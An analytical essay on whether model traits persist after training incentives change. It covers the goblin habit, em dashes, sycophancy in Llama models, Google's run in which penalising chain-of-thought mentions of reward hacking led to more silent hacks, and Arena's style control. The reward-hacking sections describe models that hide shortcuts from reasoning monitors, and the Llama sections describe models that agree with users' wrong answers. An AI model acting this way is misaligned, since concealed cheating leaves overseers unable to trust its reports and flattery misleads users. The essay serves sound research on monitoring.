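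When OpenAI employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent, they immediately noticed the references to goblins. OpenAI added a line to the system prompt that banned mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), people found the line soon after the model's release, and the attention prompted OpenAI to publish its explanation.

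According to that account, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. OpenAI searched its fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as part of the same tic, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

This looks like carry-over rather than regeneration, because nobody had yet removed examples of the trait from GPT-5.5's training data. Even a model with no bias towards goblins would have picked up the habit from those examples.

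Carry-over alone could explain why the habit grew instead of fading, depending on where the reused rollouts came from. Suppose that 2.5% of them were written under the Nerdy prompt, that creature words were as concentrated in those rollouts as "goblin" was in ChatGPT's Nerdy responses, and that OpenAI fine-tuned the new model on them without that prompt. The average rollout would then use "goblin" nearly three times as often as a GPT-5.4 response outside Nerdy. Even if rollouts made up only half of the fine-tuning examples, a model that copied its examples faithfully would use the word about one and a half times as often as GPT-5.4 did outside Nerdy. OpenAI hasn't published the real proportions, so this shows only that carry-over could have caused an increase.

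The old Nerdy reward may also have contributed directly. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's training included it or, if so, when the company removed it.

A return-from-zero test could show whether a learning bias was also involved. To run one, OpenAI would have to repeat GPT-5.5's fine-tuning without old rollouts, check that the pre-training text contained little output from earlier ChatGPT models, and count creature words before any reinforcement learning.

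Before OpenAI published its explanation, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reported some quick tests, with ten tries per question. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time when asked for a creature beginning with G. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. The piece presented these results as evidence against the theory that training on human feedback had produced the goblins, because such an effect should have shown up. But the habit people had noticed was using "goblin" in metaphors, usually in longer answers, and a model can do that without choosing the word when asked to name something. Ten short answers would also usually miss a word that appears in, say, one response in a hundred.

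### Models trained after the clean-up

After finding the cause, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Creature-word counts from models trained entirely after that, presumably including GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and their successors, could provide the decisive evidence, but as of December 2026 neither OpenAI nor anyone else appears to have published any.

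Counting uses of "goblin" under an instruction like the one in Codex wouldn't be enough to show whether the trait persists, because the instruction suppresses the word without changing the model's weights. PC Gamer called it a "band aid solution" for this reason. OpenAI published a command that lets users run Codex with GPT-5.5 without the instruction, so researchers can easily compare outputs with and without it, at least for that model.

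If models without such a ban use creature words only as often as models did before GPT-5.1, the reward and the reused text were probably sustaining the habit. Because OpenAI removed both, it would be unclear how much each had contributed. Training one model with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered would separate their effects.

If "goblin" became common again, the result would be harder to interpret. The filter may have missed examples with the same whimsical style but different animals, or the reward for another playful personality may also favour creatures. A new model could also learn that ChatGPT talks this way from the many articles and jokes about its goblins published since April 2026. A learning bias would be the best explanation only after OpenAI had ruled out these alternatives. Even if "goblin" has disappeared, the habit may persist with a creature that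 is not on the list, so the count should cover any animal or monster used as a metaphor.

### The em dash

The overuse of em dashes, another well-known verbal habit, has been measured in both older and newer models. Instructions often failed to stop it, and Simo acknowledged that before GPT-5.1, ChatGPT might still use em dashes after a user told it not to.

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, measured the habit in twelve models in February and March 2026. Each wrote essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, first freely and then with an instruction to avoid Markdown, the symbols that chatbots use to format headings and lists. Four of the models also faced an explicit ban on em dashes. These are their rates per 1,000 words:

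| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| No Markdown | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| No Markdown or em dashes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

GPT-4.1 kept a third of its em dashes when the prompt banned them, still slightly more than the average of 3.23 in eight published essays by human writers. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, used far fewer without any instruction. The habit therefore persisted under the ban, but not after whatever OpenAI changed between the two models. Freeburg thinks the company reduced it deliberately, which is plausible, though the essays can't show how. Claude Opus 4.6 used no em dashes under the ban but plenty without it, so how well a model follows an instruction is a poor guide to its default habits. The same caution applies to GPT-5.5 in Codex.

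Em dash use fell in OpenAI's models while it was rising on the web. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* found 5.79 em dashes per 10,000 words in its sample of English-language pages for January 2023 and 11.19 for January 2026. If newer models learned from more of this text, it should have made them use more em dashes, so post-training probably outweighed this effect. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company is still discouraging em dashes, or whether they would come back if it stopped.

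## Two cases where the visible behaviour fell and something beneath it remained

A low count of em dashes shows that a model has mostly stopped using them, but not whether a tendency to use them remains. Researchers can sometimes look for such a tendency if they can examine more than finished answers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined the internal activity of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Google compared what a model wrote in its reasoning with the solutions it produced. Both found that something remained after the visible behaviour had fallen, but only Google's case shows a trait surviving.

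### Llama before and after retraining

Meta built Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, both released in 2024, from the same base weights but with different post-training, so Pandey calls the pair a natural experiment. To measure sycophancy, Pandey told each model what he or she believed was the answer to a trivia question, asked whether it was correct, and counted how often the model agreed when the answer was wrong. Llama 3.1 agreed 39% of the time and Llama 3.3 agreed 3.5% of the time.

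Pandey then examined the models' attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Each model has 5,120. Pandey ranked them by how differently they responded when the user's answer was wrong and when it was right. A second ranking used statements that the model had to judge true or false, with no user's belief involved. If the two rankings were unrelated, their top 72 heads would have about one in common. They had 57 in common in Llama 3.1 and 51 in Llama 3.3.

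In both models, largely the same heads respond to a falsehood whether or not a user has endorsed it. Pandey concludes that the models register the user's error even when they agree with the user, and that Meta's retraining masked this mechanism without removing it. "Register" here means a measurable pattern of activity, and Pandey does not claim that the models have knowledge or intentions.

Each count compares two lists within one model, so the counts don't show whether the 51 heads in Llama 3.3 are among the original 57 in Llama 3.1. Most of them probably are, given the shared base weights. But the twelve models in Pandey's main comparison, from five companies, all had overlaps of between 40% and 87%, so a model with no connection to Llama 3.1 would probably have had a similar overlap.

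Pandey tested whether the signal affects behaviour by suppressing it inside each model and measuring agreement again. A separate test used contested matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

| | Llama 3.1-70B | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a wrong answer | 39% | 3.5% |
| Agrees with a wrong answer, signal suppressed | 49.5% | 30.5% |
| Agrees with a contested opinion | About 60% | 27% |
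| Heads on both lists | 57 of 72 | 51 of 72 |

Suppressing the signal raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 and by 27 in Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 therefore seems to depend more on the signal when it contradicts a user. But even with the signal suppressed, Llama 3.3 agreed less often than Llama 3.1 did with the signal intact, so the retraining probably changed something else too.

Agreement on the opinion test fell by more than half. Contested opinions have no right answer, and Pandey found that the internal pattern for agreeing with them is nearly unrelated to the pattern for falsehood, so the drop suggests that Llama 3.3 had become less agreeable in general as well as better at correcting errors. A model that had only become more likely to answer "no" would produce the same results, so it would help to know how often each model confirmed a correct answer.

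### An error signal is not a habit of flattery

The activity that survived in Llama 3.3 distinguishes false statements from true ones. A model could have that activity whether or not it tended to flatter anyone, just as a shop assistant who stops praising ill-fitting clothes can still see that they don't fit. Its survival is therefore not evidence that a tendency to flatter remains.

Suppressing the signal made both Llama models agree more, so it appears to work against flattery. The effect was larger in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, where silencing the shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%. But in Qwen3-8B, which initially agreed with every wrong answer, silencing the shared heads instead lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. The heads therefore can't be described simply as reducing flattery or causing it.

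Llama 3.3 agreed with nearly a third of wrong answers once the signal was suppressed, which is better evidence for a latent tendency to agree that the signal normally prevents from showing. However, without the signal the model might treat the user's answer as correct, and then its agreement would be an ordinary mistake. Pandey's results for Gemma count against this explanation, because silencing the heads left its accuracy on isolated statements at about 70%. But Gemma 2 2B is a much smaller model that had not gone through Meta's retraining, and the intervention was different, so a latent tendency in Llama 3.3 is plausible but not established.

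Comparing Mistral 7B with Zephyr 7B makes it even harder to treat the signal as hidden flattery. Zephyr, a chat model made from Mistral with preference training, was 3.6 times as sycophantic, yet the correlation between the two rankings of all the model's heads was almost the same (0.846 in Mistral and 0.848 in Zephyr). Pandey counts this as a replication because the internal structure again persisted through retraining. But sycophancy rose in this pair and fell more than tenfold in the other, so the structure's presence is almost no guide to how much a model flatters.

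A latent tendency, if there is one, would also not be regeneration. Meta started both models from the same base weights, so anything they have in common may have carried over. Testing whether a trait returns from zero would require a new model trained without old weights or text from old models.

Any evidence of a learning bias in the paper concerns the error signal itself. Pandey found a similar overlap in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where 7 of the top 15 heads appeared on both lists, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Pre-training on text therefore seems to create the signal before anyone rewards the model for correcting users. Models from five companies with different training data all have the signal, as a learning bias would predict, although the companies' data probably had a lot in common.

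The Llama pair is also a weaker natural experiment than Pandey's description suggests. We can't tell from the comparison which parts of post-training Meta changed, or even whether it was trying to reduce flattery. The trait changed a lot, but we don't know of a change in incentives that would explain it.

The result is also narrow. Pandey tested single replies to trivia questions, so the 3.5% doesn't measure how often Llama 3.3 drops a correct answer when a user objects, which Yao and colleagues found to be a distinct behaviour. All the models are open-weight, because looking inside a model requires its weights. They are also old by the standards of late 2026, and current commercial models may differ.

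### Retraining with a known reward

Pandey dealt with the missing incentive by retraining two smaller models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, on 1,000 pairs of responses each. In every pair one response was marked as better, and training made it more likely relative to the other. The better response corrected the user's answer when it was wrong and agreed with it when it was right. Without the pairs where the user was right, a model could have scored well by contradicting everyone.

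Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. Each training run took at most an hour on a single graphics processor. The evaluation used only 50 held-out trivia questions, so Mistral's 2% is probably one sycophantic answer, and the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, such a large fall after so little training is good evidence that changing what training favours readily changes how often a model agrees with false answers.

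To measure the internal signal, Pandey trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activity whether the user was wrong, then used it to tell false statements from true ones. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false statement above a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would score 0.5. As a control, Pandey trained copies of both models on the same prompts with the better and worse responses shuffled at random, so that the data favoured neither correcting the user nor agreeing.

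| Classifier score | Before retraining | After training against sycophancy | After training on shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

All the changes are smaller than 0.05, the margin Pandey set in advance for treating the signal as unchanged. For Mistral, this is convincing evidence that the signal persisted. In Gemma, the classifier was not much better than guessing even before retraining, and it lost about 15% of that small advantage. The loss could easily be chance, but a classifier that weak is poor evidence that anything persisted.

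The reward should also have preserved the error signal. A model could earn the reward in this experiment only by agreeing with right answers and correcting wrong ones, which requires telling them apart. Training therefore penalised flattery but favoured keeping the error signal. A trait's survival may point to a learning bias when training has penalised that trait, but training did not penalise this signal.

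Pandey suggests that training of this kind may be fragile, because some prompts might bring the agreement back. Pandey could check this by training the less sycophantic models further on the shuffled pairs, which would neither reward nor penalise flattery. If Mistral's sycophancy then rose from 2% back towards 28%, that would reveal a tendency that the first round of training had suppressed, though the rise could still come from the old weights.

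### Google's accidental penalty

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) explains that this helps models with difficult problems and helps safety researchers see how a model reached its answer. These researchers often look for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs without doing the calculation.

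In October 2026 Google described a small training run that had accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. The run did not contribute to any production model. The figures come from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

People can easily misinterpret the three main figures, because each counts something different:

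| What Google measured | Change during the run | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms | Down 61% | The relative change in how often the terms appeared |
| Solution features associated with hacking | Up 26% | The relative change in how often the features appeared |
| Silent reward hacks | 11.2% to 36.4% | The share of all reward hacks that the model did not mention |

The 61% figure measures a fall in the use of certain words, not in the number of shortcuts or even the number that the model openly discussed. A short calculation shows how much difference this makes.

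Suppose the model takes 100 shortcuts at the start, discussing 88.8 and hiding 11.2. If discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, 34.6 would remain at the end. Since 36.4% of shortcuts were hidden by then, those 34.6 would be the other 63.6%, for a total of about 54. The accident would look like a success because the model's cheating would have fallen by nearly half.

The features of the solutions suggest the opposite. If shortcuts rose by 26% along with those features, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, about 46 of them silent and 80 discussed. Discussed shortcuts would then have fallen by only 10%, while silent ones would have roughly quadrupled.

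These numbers are compatible with a 61% fall in hacking-related terms if the model also used about 43% as many of those terms as before for each shortcut it discussed. A response that used to call its method a "hack" several times might now do so once, and would still count as open about the shortcut. Google's figures don't establish that this happened. The solution features are only a proxy for shortcuts, but the calculation based on them is more credible than the one that treats a count of words as a count of actions.

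None of the figures measures how often the model took shortcuts. A silent share of 36.4% would mean silent shortcuts in 0.7% of all responses if the model took shortcuts in 2% of them, and in 18% if it took shortcuts in half.

Google also had a similar run for comparison, which most natural experiments with commercial models lack. In that run, after the company stopped exposing the reasoning to the penalty, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly strong evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the mentions to fall. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hack-like solutions, because a model may discover more shortcuts during any long reinforcement-learning run.

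### Why the sign can respond when the trait doesn't

In this case, the trait is taking shortcuts. Mentioning them is a *visible sign* of the trait, which observers count because the two usually occur together. A reward can affect either one, depending on what the grader can detect.

An invented scoring scheme shows how. A shortcut always passes the task's tests and earns 1 point, while an honest attempt passes half the time and so earns 0.5 on average. The grader deducts 1.5 points whenever it notices a shortcut. It notices 80% of shortcuts when the reasoning mentions them and 20% when it doesn't. The average scores are:

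- openly discussed shortcut: 1 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.2
- honest attempt: 0.5
- silent shortcut: 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7

The developer meant honest attempts to earn the most reward. They earn more than open shortcuts but less than silent ones. Reinforcement learning will therefore favour silent shortcuts, even if the model never plans to deceive. If the grader cannot see the reasoning, it notices 20% of shortcuts whether they are open or silent, so silence no longer helps. But shortcuts still earn more than honest attempts. To reverse this, the grader would have to catch more than a third of shortcuts from the solutions alone.

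A much smaller advantage for silence than this can still have a large effect. The odds that a shortcut was silent rose about 4.5-fold during Google's run. In the two-step model with perfect copying, the odds would rise that much in 100 rounds of selection if a silent shortcut left 1.5% more copies per round than an open one.

A model can stop mentioning a simple shortcut in its written reasoning and still take it almost as easily. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) studied hacks that the model could carry out without written reasoning, and treats mentioning them as a separate propensity. Models that had learned to hack frequently through reinforcement learning mentioned it inconsistently, and generally only in passing. A complicated hack may be harder to conceal, because a model that has to work it out in writing can't do it without that reasoning.

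Anthropic had an accident similar to Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such incident. OpenAI had earlier studied the effect of training against written reasoning deliberately, in *CoT Monitoring*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, OpenAI found that models under enough of this pressure learn to hide their intent and still hack substantially.

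### Choosing a second measure

Google could tell that the fall in hacking-related terms was misleading because it had also examined the solutions. The model could lower its count of hacking terms by changing the words in its reasoning, but that could not remove a shortcut from the finished program. Checking whether a trait has responded to a new reward therefore requires a second measure that tracks the trait but that the reward does not act on directly.

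Pandey's error signal is not a suitable second measure of sycophancy because it stayed much the same whether sycophancy rose or fell. Agreement with contested opinions is more useful. It suggests that Llama 3.3 did become less agreeable, though by much less than the tenfold fall on trivia questions implies. But it would lose its value as a measure if Meta had trained the model directly on such opinions.

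Internal activity can provide a better measure of other traits. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and detectors for it that work while a model is running. Such a detector could reveal a shortcut that the model's reasoning doesn't mention. But if a developer penalised the model whenever the detector fired, training might favour shortcuts that don't set it off, just as Google's penalty favoured shortcuts the model didn't discuss. The developer would then need another measure to tell whether cheating had fallen.

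A developer can also look at the scores. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. In a case like Google's, a developer could usefully measure the pressure on taking shortcuts separately from the pressure on mentioning them. If staying silent about shortcuts raised the scores but taking them did not lower the scores, the developer could expect a misleading improvement before it appeared in the results.

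The distinction also affects how to read current news. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the evaluators identified cheating from what the models did, the trait itself has become rarer on those tasks. If they relied on the models' written reasoning, the models may only have become less likely to mention cheating.

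## A leaderboard that stopped rewarding length and formatting

A popular leaderboard can change what many companies gain from a trait at once, whereas a company that changes its reward signals affects only its own models. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, did this by publishing a ranking that no longer credits models for long, heavily formatted answers. Length and formatting are also much easier to count than flattery. The case is not clear-cut, though, because the people who vote on Arena continued to prefer longer answers.

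### How Arena ranks models

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the Arena site in 2023. A visitor types a prompt and reads answers from two randomly chosen models, whose names the site hides. The visitor then votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both bad". Arena calls each comparison a battle. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), an economic study of Arena's data, reports that the site had collected more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025.

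Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Arena uses logistic regression to find the strengths that best fit all the votes. It then converts them to the scale of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. One unit of β is therefore 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their battles, excluding ties.

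### Taking style out of the score

In 2024 some people wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post of 29 August 2024 from the group that then ran the site, suggested that part of the answer was style. It introduced *style control*, which adds four terms to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

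The four z's measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. Each γ measures how strongly that difference goes with winning. For length,

z₁ = normalise((length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B))

where length is in tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens hardly matter in an answer of 500, but they double an answer of 20.

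The regression can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because the same model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answer happens to be the longer one, the regression raises γ₁ and lowers the β of models that always write long answers.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold text to 0.056. Much of the apparent appeal of formatting therefore came from long answers having more of it.

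In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues reported that the length coefficient was 0.2381 by April 2025. Multiplying by 174 gives about 41 rating points per unit, but the size of a unit is unclear because LMSYS's post doesn't define "normalise". Normalising usually means dividing by the standard deviation, which would fit the post's remark that coefficients need normalising before they can be compared.

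If the standard deviation of the relative difference in length is 0.3, one unit means an answer is 1.86 times as long as the other, and an answer twice as long gains 46 points. If LMSYS had used the raw ratio, a full unit would mean the other answer was empty, and an answer twice as long would gain only 14 points.

On the more likely reading, a model that always writes nearly twice as much as its rival but otherwise matches it wins 56% of the votes. The original formula puts it 41 points ahead. With style control, the length term accounts for the extra wins, and the two models receive the same score.

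Some ranks changed a lot in August 2024. LMSYS also tried adjusting for length and formatting separately:

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

ChatGPT's then-current model stayed first under every version, so style control didn't overturn the whole ranking.

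LMSYS acknowledged that the adjustment relies on observational data, not an experiment. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be more accurate. In that case, adjusting for length through style control would also remove credit for accuracy. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to settle this.

Style control also doesn't penalise long answers, so on average a model neither gains nor loses by writing more. In the two-step model, w for length falls only to 1, so faithful copying could preserve the trait for a long time. Even if every company cared only about the new ranking, any pressure towards shorter answers would have to come from elsewhere, such as the cost of generating text.

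### Tone, emoji and the default view

Chen and colleagues extended the method in April 2025. They used a Google model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and also counted emoji. In the regression, the coefficients were 0.029 for very positive answers, −0.026 for neutral ones and −0.043 for negative ones, all far smaller than the coefficient for length. The emoji coefficient was almost zero. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the new ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

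Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones in 64% of battles, but that figure also reflects any other differences between the models that wrote the answers. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because some users ask to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me".

It is unclear when style control became the default view. When the site, then called LMArena, relaunched in May 2025, it described style control as a feature. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which begins that July, has no entry for the switch. On 26 August 2025, Arena announced that its new search leaderboard would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" because style had different effects there. Style control was probably already the default on other boards by then, since Arena would otherwise have had little reason to announce this. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party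 page, lists style control as the default for the text ranking of October 2026.

The uncertainty matters because an optional view probably influences companies much less than the ranking everyone sees first. The change in incentives may have begun in August 2024 but not taken full effect until as much as a year later.

### The Llama 4 version made for voters

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 suggests that the optional view had not removed the incentive to please voters. Meta had entered a different version of Maverick on Arena from the one it released to the public, labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the released version to the site,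 and said it was updating its policies to prevent similar confusion.

Caoui's charts cover both versions and seven other Llama models. The experimental Maverick wrote the longest answers of the nine, had the most positive tone and used the simplest words. This is good evidence that length and cheerfulness depend on what a developer is aiming for. Meta had two versions of the same model at about the same time, and the one it had tuned to please people wrote more, which a learning bias shared by all language models couldn't explain.

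Caoui also estimates how much people like each model after accounting for its measured style, and the experimental version still scored higher than the released one. Voters may therefore have liked things about it that neither Caoui's measures nor Arena's formula captures. If so, style control would remove only part of the reward for tuning a model to win votes.

### The dispute over private testing

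Companies can also test several unreleased versions on Arena and publish the one voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper argues that this inflates scores, because a company can keep its best result and withdraw the others. Arena published a reply disputing much of the paper. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, as several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

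| Question | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| How much can private testing raise a score? | About 100 points with 10 versions, or about 50 with 20 | About 11 points with 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive |
| Do identical models get different scores? | Yes: 1,052 and 1,069 | The margins of error overlap |
| What share of the battles goes to open models? | 29.7% to open-weight models and 8.9% to fully open-source ones | 40.9% to both together |
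| Does training on Arena data help? | It raised win rates on a related test by up to 112% | That test has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it doesn't measure Arena scores |

The shares of battles barely conflict, since the paper's two figures add up to 38.6%. Arena objected to an 8.8% figure for "open source" models because it left out open-weight ones such as Llama.

The disagreement about inflated scores is more substantial. The paper gives the 100-point figure in its summary of findings and the 50-point figure in its main text. The two figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more versions can only raise the expected best score. As Arena points out, such a result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had to assume.

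Arena's figure of 11 points, on the other hand, seems to include only the gain from luck. With 3,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average, close to Arena's figure. Real versions also differ in how much people like them, and Arena considers finding the best one a legitimate use of the site.

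Real differences between the versions matter more than luck for which traits persist, because a lucky score doesn't change how a model writes. But if longer answers win votes, a company that tests 27 versions and releases the voters' favourite will tend to release one of the wordier ones. This selection among models can favour length even if training doesn't reward it. It would largely stop if companies chose by the style-controlled score, but neither side reports which score companies use.

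Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The margins of error overlap here too, but judging by this gap, a 41-point advantage from length could be worth about nine places in that part of the ranking.

In response, Arena promised to state that any company may test several versions, and to label retired models. Since September 2025, if Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it has also marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

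### Did answers become shorter or plainer?

Answers on Arena became much longer and more heavily formatted. Caoui compared battles from June to August 2024, almost all of them before style control, with battles from April to July 2025:

| Average answer | June–August 2024 | April–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 563 | 995 |
| Passages in bold | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Headers | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Bullet points | 5.0 | 14.5 |
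| Contains a table | 2% | 10% |
| Contains an emoji | 2% | 15% |

Answers became 77% longer. Bold passages also rose from about 11 per 1,000 tokens to 18, so the extra formatting isn't just a result of longer answers.

These averages don't show what style control did, because the prompts and models also changed. Among English-language battles, requests for practical guidance grew from 10% to 19%, while maths fell from 11% to 4%, and most of the models were new. Arena also shows its best models more often, so if those models write longer answers, the average can rise even when no model's answers get longer.

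Caoui adjusted for topic and calendar quarter and still found that newer models tended to write longer answers. But there is no comparison group here, as England was in the study of Scottish alcohol prices, so we can't tell whether answers would have become even longer under the old formula.

xAI's and Google's models wrote the longest answers, while Anthropic's were consistently shorter and rarely included tables. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini used tables in roughly 30% to 40% of their answers. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's models became more positive in tone over time, but Anthropic's hardly did. All these companies faced the same leaderboard and trained broadly similar kinds of network, so neither Arena's formula nor a universal learning bias determines how long an answer is. Each company's own choices must matter a great deal. This fits the telephone-game experiments of Perez and colleagues,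 in which post-training changed the length that models' texts drifted towards.

A fixed set of prompts avoids the problem of changing topics. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, tested 76 models on YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. The reference answer to a prompt about the largest planet in the solar system, for example, is "Jupiter". The researchers count how many characters longer each response is than the reference answer, take each model's median for each of three kinds of prompt, and average the three medians.

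GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the least wordy, with 23 extra characters. GPT-5.2 came ninth with 87. Among the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. If there were no trend, a correlation that large would still turn up by chance more than one time in ten. Some new models can also be very brief. GPT-5 had the fewest extra characters of any model on factual questions, at 8.5.

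YapBench therefore gives no sign that models became briefer after August 2024, but its evidence that they became wordier is weak. It also measures only unnecessary words on very easy questions, so models could have stayed equally brief on those while writing much longer answers to the harder questions people ask on Arena.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have compared models before and after style control while accounting for these other changes. Researchers could do this by sending the same varied prompts to every model still available and arranging the results by release date. For retired models, they could use Arena's published conversations, which include counts of tokens and formatting.

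They would then need companies that depend less on the ranking as a comparison. The number of privately tested versions is a rough guide to how much a company depends on it. Meta and Google tested many, while Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories. The estimated effect of the new formula would be

(change in length at companies that depend on Arena) − (change in length at other companies)

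For example, suppose the dependent companies' answers grew by 50%, from 600 tokens to 900, while the others' grew by 75%, from 400 to 700. If the dependent companies' answers had also grown by 75%, they would have reached 1,050 tokens. The formula would therefore have shortened them by 14% relative to that length, even though both groups' answers became longer.

The comparison would still have weaknesses. Academic laboratories often train on text written by commercial models, so a change in one group can spread to the other. New models also take months to develop, and the date of the default switch is uncertain.

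Arena's search leaderboard offers another comparison, because its default formula went back to rewarding style in August 2025. If style control shortens answers, a company's ordinary chat answers should have become shorter relative to its search answers. Two facts limit this comparison: Arena made the exception because style works differently in search, and companies often use the same underlying model for both.

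### Why most of the reward for length remained

Even if a careful study found that style control had no effect on response length, that wouldn't be evidence of a learning bias, because Arena changed its formula without changing what voters liked. The length coefficient was almost the same in April 2025 as in August 2024. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, also found that the style coefficients were fairly stable. A company that wants people to like its product therefore still has a reason to give them long answers, even if the leaderboard controls for length.

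Caoui estimates both the average preference for length and how much it varies between users. If preferences follow a normal distribution, as the study assumes, about a quarter of users prefer shorter answers to a typical prompt. The average is uncertain, since it is much smaller when the analysis ignores differences between users. Caoui acknowledges that it also partly reflects a preference for complete answers, which tend to be longer.

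Human preferences also enter training directly, through reward models or, as Arena notes, AI judges that stand in for people. Borisov and colleagues cite earlier research in which reward models learned to score longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't make them more helpful. Arena's new formula doesn't change a company's reward model, but developers could make a similar correction by adding a term for length, since they often fit reward models with the same Bradley–Terry formula.

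Automated judges may favour length even more than people do. The evidence comes from AlpacaEval, which made a similar change a few months before Arena. It has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's, and reports how often the judge prefers the model's answers. Its creators had left length uncontrolled because people in their data showed similar biases, but the problem became apparent once others used the test as a leaderboard.

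*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrected for the judge's preference for length by fitting a regression with a length term and removing that term from the win rate. The correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's ranking still rewarded length at the time, and removing the judge's preference brought the scores closer to it, so the judge probably favored length more than Arena's human voters did. A company that trains on such a judge's scores could therefore reward length more strongly than those voters did.

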